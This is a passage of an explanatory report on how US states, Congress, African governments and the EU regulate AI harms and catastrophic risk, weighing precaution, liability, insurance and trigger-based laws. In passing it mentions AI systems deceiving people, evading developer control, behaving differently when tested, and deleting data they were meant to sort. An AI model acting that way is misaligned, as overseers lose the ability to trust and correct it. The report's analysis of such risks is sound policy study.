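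The most immediate conflict is over *preemption*, the power of Congress to override state law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The draft disappointed people on both sides. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

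It is unclear how much consumer protection the freeze would have removed. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also describes it as covering laws on AI *development*, which might not include a ban on using AI to defraud people. But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their fear is reasonable, because a court could treat Minnesota's ban on apps that undress people in photographs as a rule about how a company builds its product.

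Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for those who deploy or use AI. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she has not released the full text.

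Others would divide the work by level of government. In November, the National Governors Association asked Congress to oversee national and international risks and leave the protection of consumers, workers and children to the states, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, proposed a similar division at a debate in Washington on 1 December, where he objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

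These bills are the best support for the distraction claim, though in an altered form. Legislators had not forgotten present harms, but they considered limiting the states' power to deal with them as part of a bargain over a national safety law. That bargain is a political choice, since audits of frontier developers work equally well whether or not Colorado may regulate hiring software.

### Governments with little influence over developers

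The choice looks different in countries where nobody builds frontier models. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, as well as the national AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union's own strategy. They rated each country's documents for their emphasis on development and on safety.

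Every strategy strongly emphasised development. Nigeria, for instance, ties AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy. Attention to safety varied widely. The researchers rated it high in the strategies of Nigeria and Morocco and low in those of six countries, including Egypt and Senegal. When governments discussed risks, they focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They said little about concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or increasingly capable frontier systems. The researchers based their ratings on their own reading of a small set of public documents, and a government's speeches may differ from what its agencies do.

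Discussion of extinction has evidently not displaced present harms from the agenda in these countries. Both kinds of risk compete with economic growth for lawmakers' attention, and present harms get more of it because they are familiar and have visible victims. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips helped to inflame ethnic tensions. Kenya can pass laws to punish the people who make such clips, but it cannot require an American company to test a model before training the next one.

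Giving priority to present harms may therefore be a sensible use of limited power. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this explanation but worry that rules and infrastructure chosen now will be hard to change later. Africa produces less than 0.5 per cent of the world's machine learning and large language models, and only one African country is in the international network of AI safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan want African governments to take part in international negotiations on frontier AI before those rules are settled. That would cost much less than building a domestic regulator for frontier models. It would give these governments a say in the negotiations but no direct control over developers.

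## How can law treat a disaster whose probability is unknown?

A legislature that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has to decide how much prevention is worth paying for. Officials can look up how often most harms occur, but for this one they have only a few experiments, some alarming incidents and expert guesses that differ by a factor of ten. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to decide without reliable odds. They disagree mainly about whether a regulator should review AI systems before release or courts should make companies pay for harm afterwards.

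### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people know the odds, from *uncertainty*, where they do not. A house fire is a risk in this sense, while an AI system helping someone kill a million people is an uncertainty. In phrases such as "existential risk", the word "risk" covers both.

American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981. To assess a limit on air pollution, an agency estimates how many deaths the limit would prevent, puts a dollar value on preventing them and compares that with what factories would have to spend. For a rare disaster, the benefit of a rule is the damage the disaster would cause multiplied by how much the rule reduces its probability. An agency cannot calculate that benefit if nobody knows the probability, but leaving the disaster out of the calculation in effect sets its probability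 at zero. Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) warns that conventional analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss dangers that are hard to quantify.

### A rule that costs $5 billion a year

Suppose a safety rule costs AI companies and their customers $5 billion a year and might prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion in damage. The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.5 percentage points, because 0.5 per cent of $1 trillion is $5 billion. If the yearly chance without the rule is 1 per cent, stopping a quarter of such disasters would cut it by 0.25 points, which is too little to justify the cost. The rule would be worth its cost if it stopped three-quarters of them, a cut of 0.75 points.

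| Cut in the yearly chance (percentage points) | Expected benefit per year | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.1 billion | −$4.9 billion |
| 0.1 | $1 billion | −$4 billion |
| 0.5 | $5 billion | 0 |
| 1 | $10 billion | +$5 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | +$25 billion |

Nobody can rule out any of these figures for AI. An agency could average them, which gives a cut of 0.92 points and a benefit of $9.2 billion, so the rule passes. But if the agency leaves out the highest guess, which comes from its most worried adviser, the average falls to 0.40 points and the rule fails.

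Some real forecasts are close to the break-even point. After the Cambridge laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues' forecasters estimated a 0.2 per cent chance of a human-caused outbreak on roughly this scale in 2028. At that probability, even a rule that prevented every such outbreak would cost more than it saved. At 0.7 per cent, their estimate if a new trial went badly, a rule that prevented about 70 per cent of the outbreaks would break even. Because one trial could change whether the rule is worth its cost, a government unsure about the rule has good reason to fund the trial.

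### Choosing the least bad worst case

*Maximin* is a decision rule that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. In the example, the worst outcome without the safety rule is a loss of $1 trillion. If the safety rule is certain to prevent the disaster, the worst outcome with it is $5 billion spent for nothing, so maximin favours the safety rule. It would still do so if the safety rule cost $900 billion a year, or if the disaster had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

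If a rule might not prevent the disaster, a strict reading of maximin rejects it. The worst outcome with the rule is the disaster plus the rule's $5 billion cost, which is slightly worse than the disaster alone. Supporters of maximin presumably mean that governments should make the worst outcome less likely, but that still requires comparing probabilities, if only roughly.

Regulators who follow maximin also disregard the benefits society gives up, unless losing them is itself a catastrophe. Suppose a strict law delayed an AI system that would have designed a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic. Mass death would then be possible with or without the law, and maximin would be little help in deciding whether to pass it. Kolt reports that Cass Sunstein, the law professor who has examined maximin in most detail, considers it a poor guide to most public policy but valuable when regulators cannot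 assign a probability to a possible catastrophe.

### Review before release

Arbel and colleagues think AI is such a case. They favour a maximin version of the precautionary principle, the view that serious possible harm can justify regulation before anyone has proven or quantified it. They do not consider a large AI calamity likely, and an existential one even less so, but they want regulators to act against plausible worst cases now rather than wait years or decades for better estimates of the odds.

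Arbel and colleagues' best reply to people who expect great benefits from AI is that caution is easier to reverse than extinction. If today's rules turn out to be too strict, a later generation can speed up development. That would recover most of the delayed benefits but not all, because a patient who dies before a cancer drug arrives gains nothing from a later change of policy. The argument is therefore stronger for slowing a narrow class of dangerous systems than for slowing AI in general. Arbel and colleagues do not want a ban, and would relax the rules if humanity needed a powerful AI system against an asteroid or a pandemic. They recognise that there might then be too little time to build one, but deny that this justifies having no regulation.

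Supporters of licensing want a regulator to approve AI systems before companies develop and deploy them. They argue that lawsuits and fines are not enough because courts have too little time and money, harms are hard to trace to a particular company, enforcement is slow, and penalties may be too small to deter. Some mistakes in design or training might also be impossible to correct later. A licence could allow valuable, low-risk uses and forbid others.

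Arbel and colleagues give an example of such a mistake from an OpenAI experiment with an early language model. A programming error reversed the reward, so training favoured the answers people had rated lowest. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an error as a major accident. A licence granted before training would not have caught a bug introduced afterwards, but one that required automatic alarms during training might have.

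Prior approval changes who has to produce evidence, but the regulator must still decide how much is enough. If it demanded proof of safety, it would face Dean Ball's objection that no manufacturer can prove a negative. If it required only the usual tests, it might approve a dangerous model, because nobody yet knows which tests to require.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) answers critics who think the odds of catastrophe are too uncertain to justify any restriction. Two of these critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argue that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate much of existing law, and that governments already act on rough estimates when they deal with pandemics and climate change.

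Tokson also argues that the estimates for AI have some basis in past events. Programs already beat people at chess and Go, one system meant to quickly sort data deleted it instead, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. He would use such precedents to estimate the probability of each step towards human extinction and multiply the results. But they mostly show that each step is possible, not how likely it is. He also writes that most AI experts see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equivalent, but in the 2023 AI Impacts survey the median answer reached 10 per cent on only one of two similar questions. His more modest claim, that lawmakers may act on rough estimates, does not depend on that figure.

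### Several independent safeguards

Kolt also worries about extreme harms but rejects strict precaution because it ignores what people lose when they go without a technology. He notes that some pandemic lockdowns did harm by reducing access to healthcare. He takes the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for unexpected events with extreme effects, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt argues that companies are unlikely to prevent such events on their own because they compete on performance and bear little of the harm to society.

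He would keep cost-benefit analysis but give more weight to the worst outcomes. He doesn't say how much more, which makes the advice hard to apply. In the example above, doubling the weight of the disaster lowers the break-even cut from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points, and a tenfold weight lowers it to 0.05.

Kolt's proposal for a portfolio of unrelated safeguards is easier to use. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If they share a weakness, such as relying on the developer's own tests, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. This reasoning applies whether or not the disaster is likely. Among other measures, Kolt suggests that chip makers and cloud companies vet their customers, private auditors compete to inspect AI systems, and companies spend more on safety research.

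He also wants regulators to test their own methods. An agency could offer rewards to people who find flaws in risky AI systems, vary the rewards at random to see which work best, and secretly plant some flaws to see whether anyone reports them. Such a trial would measure how well the rewards help people find flaws, but not how many disasters they prevent.

### Making companies pay for near misses

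In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes relying mainly on tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Weil argues that developers take too many risks because other people bear most of the possible harm. If developers had to pay for that harm, they would look for ways to reduce it, including ways no regulator has thought of.

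Existing negligence law falls short because someone who sues must show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares this with a car accident, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. A court would likewise ask whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, not whether it should have built the model at all. Weil therefore wants strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness and already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger.

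The other difficulty is that nobody could pay for the damage from the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, whether its system does $200 billion or $2 trillion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, so liability imposed only after the event cannot adequately deter disasters on this scale. Weil accepts this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* and adds that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would be impossible.

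He proposes charging companies after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in *punitive damages*, which are paid on top of compensation.

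Weil's scheme works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. To charge developers for the full cost of a $1 trillion disaster, courts would have to award $1 billion per near miss if there were 1,000 near misses for every disaster. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Extinction would require far larger awards. At $10 million per life, roughly what American agencies use, eight billion deaths come to $80,000 trillion, so even with 1,000 near misses, each award would have to be $80 trillion. The scheme could make developers more careful about extinction, but it could not charge them in proportion to the danger.

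Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large danger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's law review article with readers' comments, discusses this problem. Weil would allow punitive damages only where the best precautions against the small accident would also have made the disaster less likely.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss he has in mind. A jury would have to estimate the chance that the models involved could have caused a catastrophe. Dario Amodei has said that the same behaviour would be catastrophic in a more capable system, but this would not settle the estimate, because under the scheme a company pays damages for the system it actually used. Punitive damages could range from nothing, if a jury put the chance at zero, to $2 billion, if it put the chance at 0.2 per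 cent.

Weil replies that every safety policy relies on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how the system failed. That is a fair point about evidence, but a regulator has an easier task because it can order companies to isolate their test computers without specifying a probability, while a jury must decide on a sum of money.

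American courts would also resist Weil's plan. They normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never awarded them for injuries that might have happened but didn't. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Weil therefore thinks a legislature is more likely than a court to adopt his plan. A legislature could also tell companies in advance what they would owe, while a court has to wait for a case.

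### Who would insure a catastrophe?

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A company could not release a model unless an insurer sold it an affordable policy or investors put up the money instead. This would give insurers much of the power that Arbel and colleagues would give a licensing agency. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists the requirement as part of the framework Weil presented there in February.

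*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and charging developers fees based on the danger of their systems. The paper argues that Weil's proposed punitive damages may violate the constitutional right to due process, that suitable near misses may be hard to find, and that occasional jury awards would give companies only a vague idea of what to fix. It argues that fees would be clearer and cause less litigation. But the case for fees depends on the government setting them accurately, which is difficult when the probability of a disaster is unknown.

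*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) examines nuclear power as a precedent for AI. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operators of American nuclear power stations to carry insurance and caps their liability. Weil opposes a cap for AI because it would remove the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an AI system of any capability safe. A cap makes more sense if the main purpose of the law is to compensate victims quickly.

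Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also greatly raise what the people it protects pay to insure against injury. They would then be worse off if the gain in safety were worth less than the added cost.

Weil accepts that liability does little about election interference, governments that build their own AI, or foreign developers with no assets to seize. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for new drugs. Nobody knows how rare they will be, so legislators who adopt his plan have good reason to prepare that approval system at the same time.

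### The case for relying on existing law

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) argues that when regulators refuse permission as a precaution, the public loses products, jobs and economic growth that it never sees. Engineers also lose the chance to learn from trial and error, and Thierer believes this is how regulation held back nuclear power and advanced aviation. He would let developers work without prior permission in most cases. He also warns against calling for controls on "weapons of mass destruction that may be nothing of the sort", since exaggerated warnings could make people ignore real ones.

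People can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. Thierer quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says this cannot be the approach to existential risks, but replies that Bostrom's point doesn't make precaution the right default. He notes that stopping technological development would require nearly everyone in the world to stop inventing things. That is a good objection to a general halt, but it barely applies to testing a few frontier models. Thierer himself accepts some precaution for specific serious dangers, such as killer robots and police use of facial recognition.

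Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends the general rules on injury, contract, property and crime that courts have developed over centuries. These rules already cover fraud committed with AI. He says people repeatedly marvel at a new technology, such as the printing press, elevators or comic books, then fear it, then pass laws against it. He argues that such laws often fail because legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and agencies find outdated rules hard to change. He wants changes in the law to be "rare, modest, and general".

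The history supports him on harms that courts can repair, but in each of Dickinson's examples, society could safely wait and correct its mistakes later. Under general law, a judge can also order someone to stop a dangerous activity before it injures anyone. But whoever asks for the order usually has to show that the harm is likely, which nobody can do when the odds are unknown.

Dickinson and Weil both distrust detailed regulation and prefer the courts, but they disagree about whether the courts' current rules are enough. Dickinson's warning about how little legislators know also applies to Weil's juries, because they would have to put a price on a disaster that did not happen.

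### Laws that wait for a trigger

A legislature could also pass a strict law now that takes effect only when a stated capability or harm appears. This is one response to what Kolt calls the *Collingridge dilemma*, after David Collingridge. Society can easily control a new technology but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, control is difficult and expensive. A conditional law lets legislators decide early, while companies bear most of the cost later. Amodei's plan to regulate AI like aircraft now and like nuclear material later would need such a law.

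How much waiting saves depends on how late the trigger comes. Suppose the $5 billion rule would cut the yearly chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points with today's models, but by 3 points once models gain a particular ability. Each year the rule applies too early wastes $4 billion, and each year it is late loses $25 billion. Waiting is worthwhile only if it avoids more than six unnecessary years of regulation for each year the rule is late. If the later cut were 1 point, a late year would lose only $5 billion, and waiting would look much better. Tokson opposes even a flexible wait-and-see approach because he fears that restrictions would come far too late.

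A trigger based on harm, such as a number of deaths, is fairly easy to verify, although lawyers would argue about whether AI caused the deaths. But the law would apply only after people had died, so the trigger would be useless if the first disaster were extinction. A legislature could instead use a serious incident without deaths, such as another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

A trigger based on capability can work before any incident, but it depends on tests. Suppose a law applied to any model that doubles novices' success at laboratory tasks linked to biological weapons. The Cambridge trial's results were consistent with both a doubling and no effect, so the law would apply if the developer had to rule out a doubling, but not if the regulator had to prove one. The burden of proof can therefore matter as much as the threshold. Companies had also released much stronger models by the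 time legislators could study the trial's results.

Companies would have reasons not to run a test that could show their model had crossed the threshold, so the law would have to require the test and let outsiders conduct it. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. A legislature could set the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, but the law would then cover more harmless models. Weil's insurance requirement avoids a single threshold because premiums could rise gradually with a model's capabilities, but insurers would have to rely on much the same tests.

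## Which AI risks do the laws in force address?

No American statute requires developers to get approval before training or releasing an AI model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks, but these mainly require the largest developers to disclose how they assess those risks and to report serious incidents. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union goes further, with a single law that covers both catastrophic risks and present harms and lets officials order a model off the market.

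### The bill that California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when no state had a law aimed at AI catastrophes. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon that a model helped someone make or use;
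- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- losses on the same scale from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision;
- other harms of comparable severity.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, so the state could have gone to court before anyone died.

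The bill divided people who usually agree. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it because it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, but Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them, opposed it. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it, although a Democratic state senator had written it. The bill still passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

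Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

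The point about small models is sound, but it is a reason to cover more models. The point about settings applies better to present harms than to catastrophic ones. Hiring software is risky because of the decisions employers make with it, so a law can sensibly regulate that use. A general-purpose model has no single setting for a law to regulate.

### What three states kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In September 2025, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which put those recommendations into law. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes the vetoed bill as stricter.

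SB 53 dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the annual audit. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom's objection about smaller models applies equally to the law he signed. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future. It told California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

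New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version has lower fines than earlier drafts and lacks their third-party audits and whistleblower protections. The amendments delayed enforcement to January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

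Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state law based on the same core template. Anthropic supported SB 315, as did OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047.

The laws match closely, as their texts show. California's text is in AGORA's database of AI laws under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York's is in the State Senate's amending bill (2026), and Illinois's is in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

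| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue for the full duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| CBRN trigger | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Same | Same |
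| Loss-of-control trigger | A model evades the control of its developer or user | Same | Same |
| Safety framework and model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
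| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

California, New York and Illinois all require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. In California a developer may choose another reasonable schedule on its own, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

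### What counts as a catastrophe

These laws define catastrophic harm partly in terms of weapons of mass destruction, but none of them classifies an AI model as a weapon. They apply the term to what a user makes with the model's help. Information does not count as help if people can already find it in a similar form elsewhere, so a developer need not treat its model as dangerous because it repeats what is in a textbook.

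The list of weapons in these laws is narrower than the federal criminal definition, which includes ordinary bombs. A truck bomb that killed 100 people would not meet the CBRN trigger, even if a model helped someone design it. It would also not meet the third trigger, which covers a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

That third trigger also leaves a gap for cyberattacks. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model through every step of an attack that shuts down a power grid. The attack could do billions of dollars in damage, but a human would have supervised it. An attorney general might argue that a model whose safeguards the gang had removed was evading its developer's control, though courts have not tested that reading. SB 1047 would have covered the attack more clearly, because its clause on critical infrastructure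 did not require the model to act alone.

The words "single incident" exclude harms that build up. A thousand separate frauds of $1 million each don't qualify, even though together they cost as much as one catastrophe that would. Discrimination by hiring software and sexual deepfakes fall outside the definition for the same reason, and usually also because they involve none of its triggers. The definition also excludes the route to collapse through accumulated harms that Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes, except for any individual shock large enough to qualify by itself.

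The statutes have no separate category for existential risk, so the same duties apply to a foreseeable risk of 51 deaths and a foreseeable risk of human extinction. A developer may set stricter rules for extinction risks in its own safety framework, but the law does not require it to.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may fall outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. The law counts stolen model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI was testing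 its models' hacking skills, but against approved targets, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the clause applies. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition, so their shorter deadlines would not help if the attack was not reportable.

### Disclosure without approval

If a large developer finds that its new model can give expert-level help with a pathogen, California's SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessment and follow its own safety framework. The state cannot stop the release if that framework allows it with safeguards the company considers adequate. The CBRN safeguards some people propose would go further, requiring the developer to block dangerous answers whatever its own policy allowed.

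A framework still has legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own rules can face a penalty. The company may change the rules, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Before these laws, a company could quietly abandon a safety promise when a competitor caught up. Now it would have to explain the change to its customers, its employees and the press, a pressure that is much more useful against companies that care about their reputation.

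The penalties add little deterrence. A million-dollar fine is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. They could lose more by delaying a release for a week. SB 53's penalty section also covers only large developers. A start-up that trained a model above the compute threshold would have to report a critical incident, but the section sets no fine for failing to do so.

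The public will see few of the incident reports, because all three states exempt them from freedom of information laws. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Voters and other legislatures may therefore learn of a dangerous pattern long after the state government does.

Illinois adds the most substantial check, an audit that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) described in July as having no counterpart in California or New York. Auditors will see unredacted documents and assess the company's internal controls, and the company must publish a redacted copy of their report. The company chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

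The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, including the developer's own framework, but not whether the model is safe. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. In September Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems, so California may eventually close part of its gap with Illinois.

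Public officials enforce these laws. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the bill creates no right for private people to sue. New York will create an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and will charge large developers for the office's costs. A small staff with a stable budget could learn a great deal from the reports, but it would need new powers to stop a release in response to them.

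### How the EU combines both concerns

The European Union's AI Act regulates some uses of AI because they endanger individuals, and some models because their abilities could endanger society. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned a short list of practices. For example, governments and companies may not score people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act allows many other sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets credit, but classifies them as *high-risk*. Developers of such systems will have to check the training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.

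Software like Workday's would be high-risk in Europe. The Act will require those who use high-risk systems to tell the people affected, so applicants would not have to infer from the time of a rejection that a program was involved, as Derek Mobley did. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

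The Act applies the concept of *systemic risk* to general-purpose models, which covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can decide that a model below the European threshold also poses systemic risk. The Commission's power partly answers Newsom's worry about small models, although officials must first notice that a model is dangerous.

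Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

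The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for banned practices is higher, at 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million, so the heaviest fines in the Act are for present harms.

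A developer must notify the Commission when its model reaches the threshold, but it can release the model without waiting for a license.

The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk are enforceable now, but people rejected by hiring software must wait for most of the Act's protection. This timetable counts against the claim that rules on catastrophic risk are harder to pass. The Commission's stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and other guidance were not ready, which is unrelated to the debate over extinction risk.

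The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The American state laws exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Therefore, neither the Act nor the state laws control the systems that most resemble weapons in the ordinary sense, such as an army's autonomous drones.

### American laws on present harms

Most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception rather than catastrophe, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* treats the RAISE Act as unusual for this reason. The other state laws usually bind the person or company that uses an AI system, and they apply regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

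The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law helps victims nationwide, but only after someone has published an image. Minnesota's ban on nudification apps intervenes earlier by targeting the tools used to make these images. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices and likenesses against AI imitation, and a 2025 Texas law targets AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

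Employment law is less consistent. In 2026 California limited employers' use of AI alone to decide whom to fire. This does almost nothing for a worker unless a manager examines the case rather than approving whatever the software recommends. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to have automated hiring and promotion tools independently audited for bias and to publish the results, but it does not forbid them to use a tool that performs badly. The city's law has the same weakness as the state laws on frontier models, because a company can comply by disclosing a problem without fixing it.

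Texas bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or violence. That standard would not help applicants such as Mobley, because under the law a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act requires companies to tell people when AI is involved in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Rejected applicants can use the notice to identify whom to sue, but it does not make the software fair.

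General laws fill some of these gaps, as the suits by Mobley and Megan Garcia show. American law as a whole covers more present harms than its AI statutes alone.

### The federal government's voluntary approach

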